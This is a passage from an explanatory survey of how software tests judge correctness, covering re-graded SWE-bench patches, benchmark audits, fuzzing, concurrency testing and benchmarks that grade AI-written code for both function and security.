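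Neither paper fully examines whether the expected values are right. Both cite experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues (2024), who found that language models often write tests that expect what a program does instead of what it should do. A model that reads the faulty word function might add a test that expects "tea" twice. That test would have a strong oracle in Banik and colleagues' sense and would kill mutants of the faulty function, but the suite would reject a corrected version of the function.

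### Patches that passed and failed a second check

The programs that AI systems submit to benchmarks contain real mistakes, unlike mutants, whose faults are inserted deliberately. Researchers can take the submissions that passed and examine them more thoroughly.

Researchers knew that wrong programs can pass their tests before coding agents existed. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a decade of work on software that repairs bugs automatically. In one early study, Qi and colleagues re-ran published repairs and found some that passed their tests but broke the program's functions. In the experiments on the programming language PHP, the repaired copy of PHP was used to help check its own test results. Smith and colleagues found that novice human programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they were given but failed others.

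An early example for language models is EvalPlus (Liu and colleagues, 2023). It gave HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks much like the word function, about 80 times as many tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-ABS* that this showed the original tests were insufficient. UTBoost (2025) applied the method to SWE-bench, using a language model to write extra tests that exposed 345 wrong patches. However, its tests changed the result for only ten of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

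Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined the passing patches of three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, including those the benchmark's grading leaves out. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed. This check is hard to dispute because the projects' developers wrote the tests before any AI tool attempted the task.

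The researchers then compared each passing patch with the reference patch. A language model tried to write a test that one patch would pass and the other would fail, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference does not prove that a patch is wrong, because an issue may allow several behaviours. The researchers inspected a sample of 77 differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the tools' reported scores by about six percentage points.

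One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy. When a certain setting was off, creating a point with real coordinates caused an error saying that the coordinates were imaginary. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the AI's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. This removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, and no benchmark test tried to create one.

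### How SWE-ABS strengthened the tests

Yu and colleagues re-graded a larger set of patches with a system called SWE-ABS. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025, and used GPT-5 to write stronger tests in two stages.

The model uses the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests to write new tests for unusual cases. It then loosens any test that depends on a detail of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a tool traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of these lines, the model writes more tests to reach them.

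In the next stage, mutation, the model writes mutants of the reference patch that are meant to be wrong but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong mutant passes the tests from the coverage stage, the model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails one of those tests, the model loosens that test. The researchers checked 100 mutants by hand and agreed with the vote on equivalence for 98.

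One task, for example, was to make the astronomy library Astropy ignore the difference between upper and lower case when reading a certain type of file, in which the word "NO" marks missing data. A mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The original tests used only the first two spellings, so the mutant passed.

Django can open a command-line program for the PostgreSQL database, and one issue required developers to pass the password through an environment variable, a named value that one program hands to another. Python accepts only text in environment variables, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 submitted patches without the conversion passed. The strengthened suite uses a number as the password, and all 25 fail.

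Across the benchmark, the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. In 251 of the 500 tasks, they rejected at least one patch that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved up to first with 65.4%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Typing and off-by-one errors were rare.

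An AI's patch to Django's administration pages is an example of wrong logic. The pages have a button that saves a copy of a record as a new one. The patch was supposed to show the button to users with permission to add records, instead of those with permission to change them, but it required both permissions. None of the original tests covered a user who could add records but not change them.

The researchers also measured how much each stage contributed:

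| Tests added | Tasks with at least one rejected patch | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| First set of new tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for unreached lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests aimed at mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Reaching the remaining lines exposed wrong patches in only eight more tasks, while using the mutants exposed them in another 53. Yu and colleagues concluded that tests need to check a line's effects closely as well as reach it. Most of the gain, however, came from asking a capable model for more test cases.

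### Strengthened tests can be wrong too

A stricter suite rejects more wrong programs, but it may also reject correct ones. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that required a peculiarity of the reference patch. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The reference patch fixed the crash and also cut the displayed text to 42 characters. The issue did not call for any limit, but a generated test required this one.

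The researchers revised the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating their main results. Without those tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The 53 tasks account for 501 rejections, almost a quarter of the total. A sceptic could reasonably prefer the lower figure, because the same team designed the tests and judged which of them were fair.

It is debatable whether the 25 patches in the password example are wrong. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the issue does not mention numeric passwords. Someone who writes a numeric password without quotation marks in a settings file would want Django to accept it. But a reviewer might say that a password should be text and that the patches did everything the issue asked. The reference patch shows what Django's developers chose to do, but it does not show that every other choice is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct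 patches differed in their code from the developers' own.

Estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from 7.8%, using only the projects' own tests, to between 15% and 20%, using SWE-ABS. A hand-checked sample gave about 11%. The estimates are based on patches from different agents, so the differences aren't due to the tests alone. Even the lowest estimate is much larger than the one or two points that often separate neighbours on the leaderboard.

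### Audits of failures

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

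For example, one issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The developer's solution contained a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests start. In another task, the developer fixed three problems in a SymPy function at once. The model receives a description of only one, but the tests check all three.

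A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. A pass on such a task is better evidence of what was in the model's training data than of its ability to solve the problem.

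OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several languages. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had examined all 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall.

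These percentages do not conflict with SWE-ABS, because the audits started from different material. Researchers who examine tasks that models fail can find correct programs that the tests reject, but they will see few wrong programs that the tests accept. Researchers who examine passing patches can find only the second kind of error. The audit behind the 59.4% covered only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so that figure amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark.

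The share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks found to have weak tests depends heavily on whether a review starts from the tests or from patches that passed them. OpenAI's reviewers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Yu and colleagues took 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed, and their stronger tests rejected at least one passing patch in 97 of them, or 64.7%. Their criterion was looser, since one rejected patch was enough to count a task. But a reviewer who reads a test suite can also easily overlook a missing test that becomes obvious once a wrong program has passed.

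Both kinds of mistake affect the top agent's score on SWE-bench Verified. The agent passed 394 of the 500 tasks, for a published score of 78.8%. If SWE-ABS was right about every rejection, 311 of the passing patches are correct. Some of the 106 failures may also be correct, but neither audit re-graded them. The true number could therefore be anywhere from 311 to 417, or 62.2% to 83.4%, a range that includes the published score.

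### The share of wrong patches that pass

The 19.8% figure is the share of passing patches that are wrong. A developer may also want to know the share of wrong patches that pass. Both shares can be calculated from Yu and colleagues' scores for models that worked through a plain command line. The table counts a patch as wrong if it fails either the original tests or the strengthened ones.

| Model | Failed the original tests | Passed, then failed the stronger tests | Share of passing patches that are wrong | Share of wrong patches that passed |
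|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 460 | 12 | 30% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 384 | 32 | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 326 | 60 | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 175 | 82 | 25% | 32% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 128 | 82 | 22% | 39% |

A passing patch from a stronger model was somewhat more likely to be right. But when a stronger model made a mistake, the original tests were much less likely to catch it. They let through 3% of Llama 4 Scout's wrong patches and 39% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. A plausible explanation is that weak models often submit patches that don't work at all, which almost any test exposes, while strong models' mistakes are more often confined to cases the developer's tests don't cover.

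The exact percentages depend on both test suites classifying patches correctly. If some of Claude's 128 failures were correct patches, more than 39% of its wrong patches would have passed, and if the stronger tests rejected some correct patches, the share would be lower. Neither error is likely to explain a roughly fifteenfold difference between the first model and the last.

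## Automated search for unforeseen inputs and thread timings

The strengthened tests in SWE-ABS caught wrong patches with cases that the original tests had left out, such as a numeric password. A language model supplied those cases a few at a time, along with the right result for each. A computer can also generate millions of inputs and try many timings when parts of a program run in parallel. Nobody can work out the right output for millions of inputs in advance, so such a search needs a different kind of oracle.

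### Rules instead of expected outputs

In property-based testing, a programmer states rules that every output must satisfy, and a tool checks them on random inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. Python has a similar tool called Hypothesis, which could test the word function like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

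@given(st.lists(st.sampled_from(["tea", "milk", "jam"])))
def test_repeated(words):
    result = repeated(words)
    assert len(result) == len(set(result))
    assert all(words.count(w) > 1 for w in result)
    assert all(w in result for w in words if words.count(w) > 1)
```

The tool generates lists from three words and runs the function on each. The assertions require the result to contain every word that occurs more than once in the list, no other words, and no word twice. Together, these conditions make up the whole specification. The assertions accept the words in any order, so the correct version that sorts its output alphabetically would pass.

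The original function fails whenever a list contains the same word three times. Hypothesis then removes and simplifies items as long as the test still fails, and reports a minimal example such as "tea", "tea", "tea".

The programmer still has to choose the kind of input well. If the tool draws from only three words, any list of seven or more must contain one of them at least three times. If it drew lists of ten random five-letter strings instead, only about one list in 1.2 trillion would contain the same string three times, and the faulty function would almost certainly keep passing.

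Most programs are harder to describe completely than the word function, so programmers often use partial rules instead. One such rule is that saving a document and opening it again must give back the same document.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing can start with even less information about what the program should do. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define it as running a program repeatedly with generated inputs that may be malformed. Most modern fuzzers also measure coverage as they go, and use it to decide which inputs to build on:

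1. A programmer writes a short piece of code, the fuzz target, that passes a string of bytes to the code under test. The programmer usually also supplies a few valid inputs, such as small image files, as seeds.
2. The fuzzer picks a saved input and changes it at random, for example by flipping bits or deleting a stretch of bytes.
3. It runs the program on the changed input, while instructions that the compiler has added record which branches run and how often.
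4. If the input reaches a new branch, or repeats a known branch sufficiently more often than before, the fuzzer saves it as material for further changes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe this rule for AFL, one of the most popular fuzzers.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for the developers.
6. The fuzzer goes back to step 2, often hundreds or thousands of times a second.

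Step 4 can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program rejects every file that does not begin with "%PDF", and checks those four characters one at a time. Random bytes would pass about once in 4.3 billion tries. But when an input begins with "%", the program goes on to check the second character. That check is a new branch, so the fuzzer saves the input. If it then changes one of the first four bytes at random on each try, it needs only about 3,000 more tries on average to find the other three characters.

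A crash is the easiest oracle to use, because hardly any program is supposed to crash, whatever its input. But many memory errors don't cause a crash. A program that reads one byte past the end of its data may get a meaningless value and carry on. A memory checker such as AddressSanitizer adds checks to the compiled program that stop it as soon as it makes such a read. Programmers can also put assertions in the code or the fuzz target, so that the program crashes whenever it breaks a stated rule. With good assertions, fuzzing becomes a form of property-based testing guided by coverage.

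Google's OSS-Fuzz applies the method to open-source software continuously and for free. In its first five months it found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, and in 2017 it was processing 10 trillion inputs a day (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, July 2026) gives no newer count, only "tens of thousands of bugs".

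They also wrote that the service has a near-zero rate of false alarms, whereas AI agents that look for vulnerabilities by reading code often report problems that don't exist. A fuzzer's report includes an input that makes the program fail, so developers can check the report by running the program once. OSS-Fuzz now attaches AI-written patches to some of its reports on memory errors. The automatic checks confirm that the crash is gone and that the functional tests still pass, but they could still accept a faulty patch, an error that Wang and colleagues found on SWE-bench. Google's engineers therefore also review the patches during the trial phase.

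### Estimating what remains

A fuzzer that has found no crash for a day may have exhausted the program or may be about to find one. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a way to tell the difference from ecology. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. Böhme treated each input as an insect and the path that it takes through the program as its species. If *n* inputs have run, and *f* paths have each been taken by exactly one of them, then

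chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ *f*/*n*.

To see why, suppose we pick one of the *n* inputs at random and pretend that it ran last. It would have been a discovery only if no other input took the same path. That is true of *f* of the *n* inputs, so the chance that we picked a discovery is *f*/*n*. The next input should have about the same chance of being one.

Böhme ran AFL with AddressSanitizer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so *f*/*n* was about 7 in a million. At that rate, AFL would find a new path about every 142,000 inputs, or every minute and a half. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the expected wait for a new path had risen to about 15 minutes. No input caused a crash during the week-long experiment.

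A new kind of crash would also count as a new behaviour, so *f*/*n* estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes such a crash. For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a much lower limit, 3 in 63.6 million, but *f*/*n* also indicates how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to exercise.

Both figures cover only the inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its seeds, and an attacker may use others. They also depend on the fuzzer drawing inputs in the same way throughout, but AFL changes its choices based on earlier results. In tests on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme still found the estimates' errors reasonably small.

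A related formula estimates the total number of paths that the fuzzer could ever find. With *S* paths found so far and *g* paths taken by exactly two inputs, it is

total ≈ *S* + *f*²/(2*g*).

After 12 hours, *S* was 4,944 and *g* was 70, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, the same method gave an estimate of 5,408, of which AFL had found 5,392. The early estimate was about 18% higher, so a tester who relied on it would have overestimated how much of the search remained.

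### The rising cost of each discovery

Google would find the same bugs in half the time with twice as many machines, but finding more bugs in the same time is harder. Using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs, Böhme and Falk showed that the number of additional bugs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of machines. If finding one more bug takes twice as many machines, finding five more takes 32 times as many. The same pattern held for reaching new code.

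A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that one input in a thousand triggers the most common bug in a program, one in two thousand triggers the next, one in four thousand the one after that, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then exposes about one more bug. Böhme and Falk simulated the larger fleets by speeding up the clock in their records, and assumed that the machines could share discoveries without delay, so real fleets would need more computing power than the simulations suggest.

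The kind of search matters as well as its size. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the rate of bug discovery as a power law, proportional to *t*^(−α) after time *t*. For simple fuzzers without coverage guidance, α was between 2 and 4. For participants in a bug bounty programme, it was about 0.4. If the search ran ten times as long, the fuzzers' rate would fall to a hundredth or less of its earlier value, and the participants' rate to about two fifths. A likely reason is that a crowd tries many different methods, while a fuzzer keeps repeating one.

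Developers can try to direct extra fuzzing to where it will help most. *Raise or Check*, published in October 2026, simulated several strategies for this, using predictions of where vulnerabilities were likely. Even the most efficient strategy used about 92 additional fuzzing sessions for each vulnerability found.

### Bugs that survive years of fuzzing

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes vulnerabilities that a security researcher found in projects long enrolled in OSS-Fuzz. In December 2024 he reported 29 new ones in GStreamer, a library for playing audio and video that had been fuzzed continuously for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzz targets, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 139 targets. In another case, Ubuntu's document viewer relied on a library that OSS-Fuzz did not test at all,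 and an attacker could use a malicious file to exploit a fault in that library and take over the computer.

More fuzz targets can close such gaps, and language models can write them. According to SC Media, AI-written targets reached 370,000 additional lines in 272 projects and found 26 bugs that Google said its existing targets could not have found.

Other bugs survive even in code that the fuzzer reaches. In one of GitHub's examples, a function in a web server divides by a number that becomes zero only if a field in the request equals 4,312. The fuzzer ran this line 1,910 times without trying that value. Coverage feedback could not help it find the value, because the division runs along the same branch for every value. Fuzzers can also miss bugs that need very large inputs or long runs. One bug in an XML library needs an input of more than two gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to about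 one megabyte. A bug in a PDF library took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers usually stop each run after well under a second.

Wrong answers are even harder to find because they usually don't cause a crash. The original word function handles every list of words without crashing, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would never report a fault in it. Such a fuzzer would also miss the fault in the Django patch that hid a button from users who were entitled to it. A fuzzer can find these faults only if somebody has at least partly specified the correct behaviour.

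### A lost update

Testing a program with multiple threads takes more than choosing inputs. Threads are sequences of steps that a computer can run alongside each other, and the same input can lead to different results depending on when the operating system runs each one.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, give an example in Java with one function for withdrawals and another for deposits. Each reads an account's balance, computes the new balance and writes it back. Suppose that the balance is 100, and that one thread withdraws 30 while another deposits 50:

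| Step | Withdrawal | Deposit | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Computes 70 | | 100 |
| 4 | | Computes 150 | 100 |
| 5 | Writes 70 | | 70 |
| 6 | | Writes 150 | 150 |

The balance should be 120, but the deposit has overwritten the withdrawal. Programmers call this a lost update. Marking both functions as `synchronized` fixes it, because one thread must then wait until the other has finished.

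An interleaving is one order in which the steps of parallel threads can run. Two threads of three steps each have 20 possible interleavings, and only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the right balance. An ordinary test will still pass almost every time, because the three steps take a tiny fraction of a second and the threads rarely reach them at the same moment. A tester who repeats the test a thousand times will mostly get the same two harmless orders, but a busy bank will sooner or later encounter the others.

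For *n* threads of *k* steps each, the number of interleavings is

(*nk*)!/(*k*!)ⁿ.

The steps of *n* threads with *k* steps each can be arranged in (*nk*)! ways, but each thread must take its own steps in order, so only one of the *k*! arrangements of each thread's steps is allowed. Two threads of ten steps each have 20!/(10!)² = 184,756 interleavings, and three have about 5.6 trillion.

Some tools can detect a possible timing bug even when the threads don't run in the order that triggers it. A race detector such as ThreadSanitizer warns about data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it, even if the result happens to be right. Li and colleagues cite studies in which most data races were harmless. The detector can also miss bugs. If each function locked the balance once to read it and again to write it, there would be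 no data race, but an update could still be lost if another thread changed the balance between the two locks.

### Random priorities

A tester doesn't need to try every interleaving if most bugs depend on the order of only a few steps. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu et al., 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs from four large open-source programs (MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice). Enforcing a certain order between two threads was enough to trigger 96% of the bugs, and enforcing an order among at most four memory accesses was enough to trigger 92%. People had already found and fixed these bugs, so more complicated ones may be under-represented.

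Burckhardt and colleagues (2010) turned this observation into a method of testing, probabilistic concurrency testing or PCT. It takes control of the threads away from the operating system and works as follows for a bug that depends on *d* ordering constraints:

1. Give each thread a different priority at random.
2. Choose *d* − 1 points at random among the steps of the run.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority among those that can proceed.
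4. On reaching a chosen point, move the running thread to the bottom of the order.

With *n* threads and *K* steps in total (all threads together, unlike the *k* above), each run finds the bug with a probability of at least

1/(*n* *K*^(*d*−1)).

Roughly, the factor 1/*n* is the chance of giving the right thread its priority, and each factor 1/*K* is the chance of placing one change at the right step.

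The lost update has *d* = 2, since each thread must read the balance before the other writes it. With two threads and six steps, the formula guarantees a chance of at least 1 in 12. The actual chance is 1 in 3. Whichever thread starts, the bug appears if the change comes just before that thread's second or third step, so two of the six possible points trigger it. The other thread then runs from start to finish, and the first thread overwrites its result.

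A run of 1,000 steps has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding such a bug. By the rule of three, about 6,000 runs would find it with 95% confidence, even though two threads of 500 steps have some 10²⁹⁹ interleavings. If the bug requires a third ordering constraint, the guaranteed chance falls to 1 in 2 million, and the same confidence would take about 6 million runs. The guarantee applies to one fixed input, and the test must be able to detect the failure, so in the bank example somebody has to write an assertion that the balance is 120.

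### Model checking of AI-written programs

Wherever more than one thread could take the next step, a model checker systematically tries each choice, returning to that point to try the next one. In principle it covers every interleaving, but their number grows so fast that testers must keep programs small or limit the search.

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, used a model checker called Java Pathfinder to grade concurrent programs by 23 language models. They adapted 43 problems from a textbook on Java and added 72 variations that Gemini had written and they had checked. The problems limit the number of threads and repetitions, and the checker stops at a time limit or at ten times the depth it needed for the reference program. A program passes if it compiles and the checker reports no deadlock, data race, uncaught exception or other listed fault. (In a deadlock, threads wait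 for each other forever.)

| Model | Passed on the first attempt | Passed in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 62% |

These rates cover all 115 problems. Claude Opus 4.1 failed 37 of them on the first attempt. One of its programs did not compile, and Java Pathfinder reported deadlocks in 5, data races in 7 and uncaught exceptions in 9. On the other 15, Java Pathfinder stopped early. Huang and colleagues counted these as failures because the tool had finished on the reference programs, though some of the 15 may be correct. If all were, Claude's pass rate would be 81%. A similar calculation isn't possible for several other models, including GPT-5, because their published error counts don't add up to their number of failures.

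Deadlocks and data races are the faults that ordinary runs are most likely to miss. But Huang and colleagues did not also run the programs normally, so their results don't show how many faults only the model checker could find. In the deadlock report that they reproduce, two worker threads wait for new tasks that never arrive. The checker explored 26 states to a depth of 26, which suggests that it found the deadlock on the first path it tried, so an ordinary run would probably have hung too.

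The researchers also inspected 115 of the 829 passing programs by hand and found nine wrong. Four passed incorrect values between threads, two ended threads too early, two lacked the required interaction between threads, and one had incomplete definitions. In one program, the threads were supposed to share a record of a server's status, but each created its own copy. No interleaving could cause a data race, so the program passed. Java Pathfinder looked for general faults here. It can check rules about results only if the program contains them as assertions, so searching all the timings, like fuzzing more inputs, doesn't remove the need for an oracle.

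### Tests that make threads meet

A search over timings also needs a test in which threads use the same data. Many libraries have only single-threaded tests, even if their users expect them to work with several threads. *ConCovUp* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes multi-threaded tests for C and C++ libraries. The system first analyses the code to find pairs of places that access the same variable, with at least one writing to it. The agents then work out inputs that lead two threads to those places, run the test, and revise it up to three times if it misses its target.

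On nine libraries with about a million lines of code, the system covered an average of 68.1% of these pairs. Claude Code with the same model, but without the special analysis, covered 36.6%. A version that only gave the agent a list of targets covered 39.2%, so the list helped much less than working out how to reach the targets. Coverage also depended on the model, falling from 68.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 55.9% with GPT 5.4 and 28.1% with Kimi K2.5.

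The agents made a mistake much like the one in the CONCUR server program. For the compression library zlib, they often gave each thread its own data object, so the threads ran at the same time without affecting each other.

A covered pair means that two threads accessed the same memory at those two places during a run, though not necessarily in a harmful order. Cai and colleagues did not search the possible orders, and they present their tests as a starting point for tools that do. ThreadSanitizer gave 19 warnings when run with the new tests, but a warning may concern a harmless race, and the team did not report how many were real bugs.

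### Deterministic simulation

Timing problems also arise between computers. A database that runs on many machines must handle late messages, failed disks and machines that restart halfway through an operation. Testers can trigger these events on real machines, but they may never be able to reproduce the exact sequence that caused a failure.

Deterministic simulation testing runs the whole system inside one controlled process. The developers replace the clock, network and disks with simulated ones, and use a random number generator to set when messages arrive and what fails. The generator's output depends entirely on a starting number, called a seed, so the developers can repeat a failed run exactly with the same seed to find the cause. The simulated clock can also skip waiting periods, so a test of a one-hour delay need not take an hour.

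Zhou and colleagues (2021), who describe this method in a paper on the database FoundationDB, wrote the database and its simulator together from the start. An existing system is harder to adapt because any code that reads the real clock or starts its own threads can make two runs with the same seed differ. The team couldn't test outside libraries in the simulator, so they largely avoided them. They also couldn't reliably detect performance problems, because simulated machines don't take as long to do their work as real ones.

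As with fuzzing, each run samples one sequence of events, and developers must state what should remain true, for example that the database never loses a transaction it has confirmed. The simulated parts must also behave like the real ones. Several bugs got into FoundationDB because its developers thought the operating system guaranteed more than it did. They had built the same assumption into their simulator, so running it for longer would not have exposed those bugs.

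## Experiments that grade the same code for function and for security

Many security faults cause no crash or wrong answer in ordinary use and matter only when an attacker supplies an input that an ordinary user would not. To measure how often working code has such faults, researchers give a coding agent a description of what a program must do, without mentioning security. They then run two hidden test suites on the finished program, one that checks whether it works and one that attacks it. The *joint pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the program passes both suites. A security score alone would mean little, because a program that does nothing would pass the attack suite.

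### How LSCBench builds its tasks

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks in seven languages from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records. Security experts based the other 35, all in Java, on vulnerabilities in their own companies' code. For each one, the researchers had a vulnerable version of a program and a fixed version. They removed code from the vulnerable version in three ways, and asked agents to write it again:

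- In a function task, they removed only the functions that the fix had changed, a median of 94 lines.
- In a file task, they removed every file that the fix had changed, a median of 480 lines.
- In a repository task, they removed the whole program if it had fewer than 8,000 lines, and otherwise a larger part of it around the fixed files. The median was 2,480 lines.

A language model drafted the specifications from the vulnerable version without seeing the fix. A second agent that had seen the fix then reworded every clause that required the vulnerable design or gave away the solution. Every clause had to be true of both the vulnerable and the fixed versions. Five security experts checked the result.

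The security tests replay an attack on the running program and check what happens. Wu and colleagues had to write new ones, because many existing tests for the public vulnerabilities only searched the source code for certain words. A program could pass some of these if its author added the right comment. To check the new suites, the researchers ran them on programs whose results they already knew:

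| Control program | Functional suite | Security suite |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | Must pass | Must fail |
| Fixed version | Must pass | Must pass |
| Vulnerable version with the fix pasted in as comments | Not part of this check | Must fail |
| Task with nothing filled in | Must fail | Must fail |

The last control removed eight tasks in which the unfinished program passed the security suite, mostly because it could not start and so could not be attacked. The researchers dropped the vulnerabilities behind those tasks before choosing the final 150.

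### Six agents on LSCBench

Each agent had one attempt at each task. It could build and run the program and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and never saw the hidden suites.

| Model | Passed the functional suite | Passed both suites | Share of working programs that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
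| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

The joint rate is the product of the other two columns (for Claude Fable 5, 0.911 × 0.276 ≈ 0.251). Skill at writing working code made little difference to how often that code was secure. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved far fewer tasks than Claude Fable 5, but its working programs were secure almost as often. Kimi K3 had the highest functional rate and the lowest joint rate.

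Agents did not do worse on security when they had more code to write. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the functional tests on 94.0% of function-level tasks and 84.7% of repository-level tasks, but the share of tasks on which it passed both the functional and security tests rose from 20.0% to 30.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure, and so reproduces the original mistake. Agents that succeeded with a vulnerability at one task size often failed with it at another. Even Claude Fable 5 passed both sets of tests at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

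The six agents had partly different weaknesses. The best single agent passed both suites on 113 of the 450 tasks, while at least one agent passed both on 198. A second model that reviews the first one's code might therefore catch some of its mistakes, although no agent passed both suites on the remaining 252 tasks.

### An importer and a password

The agent had to rewrite the part of one Java program that saves its settings as an archive of text files and imports them again. The specification required the program to parse each file "into a mapping" of names to values, but did not specify a method. The usual library for this has a default mode, in which a file can also make the program create other objects, and a restricted mode, which reads only plain data. Both modes give the same result for an ordinary archive, but in the default mode a harmful archive can make the server do things that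 no import should do.

Kimi K3 used the default mode. It wrote 33 checks of its own and found and fixed a fault in how the program handled damaged archives, but none of its checks used a malicious archive. The program passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the restricted mode, and their programs passed both suites.

Agents did best on memory errors, with a joint pass rate of 34.3% across all six models. The defence against these errors is usually a check next to the code it protects, such as whether a list is empty, and careful programmers write it anyway. The agents did worst when the defence depended on an unwritten rule. When a program had to keep confidential information out of its output, only one of 144 attempts passed both suites.

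In one of those tasks, the agent had to write a nine-line data structure that holds a key and its password. The program prints its settings in reports that its users publish, and the neighbouring structures print all their fields. All six agents followed this convention, so the reports included the password. Claude Fable 5 ran the program and confirmed that the section appeared in the report. The developers' fix leaves both fields out of the printed settings. Wu and colleagues concluded that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, not because they consider how people will use and attack it.

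### Other benchmarks with paired tests

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with older models. The first version of their benchmark, SusVibes, appeared in December 2025. Its 186 tasks come from Python projects whose developers had once written a feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework produced working code most often, on 57.0% of the tasks. Its code passed both the functional and the security tests on only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. The highest rate of passing both was 12.9%, for Gemini 3 Pro in the same framework.

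In that framework, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four tested models solved, an average of 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure across three frameworks, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

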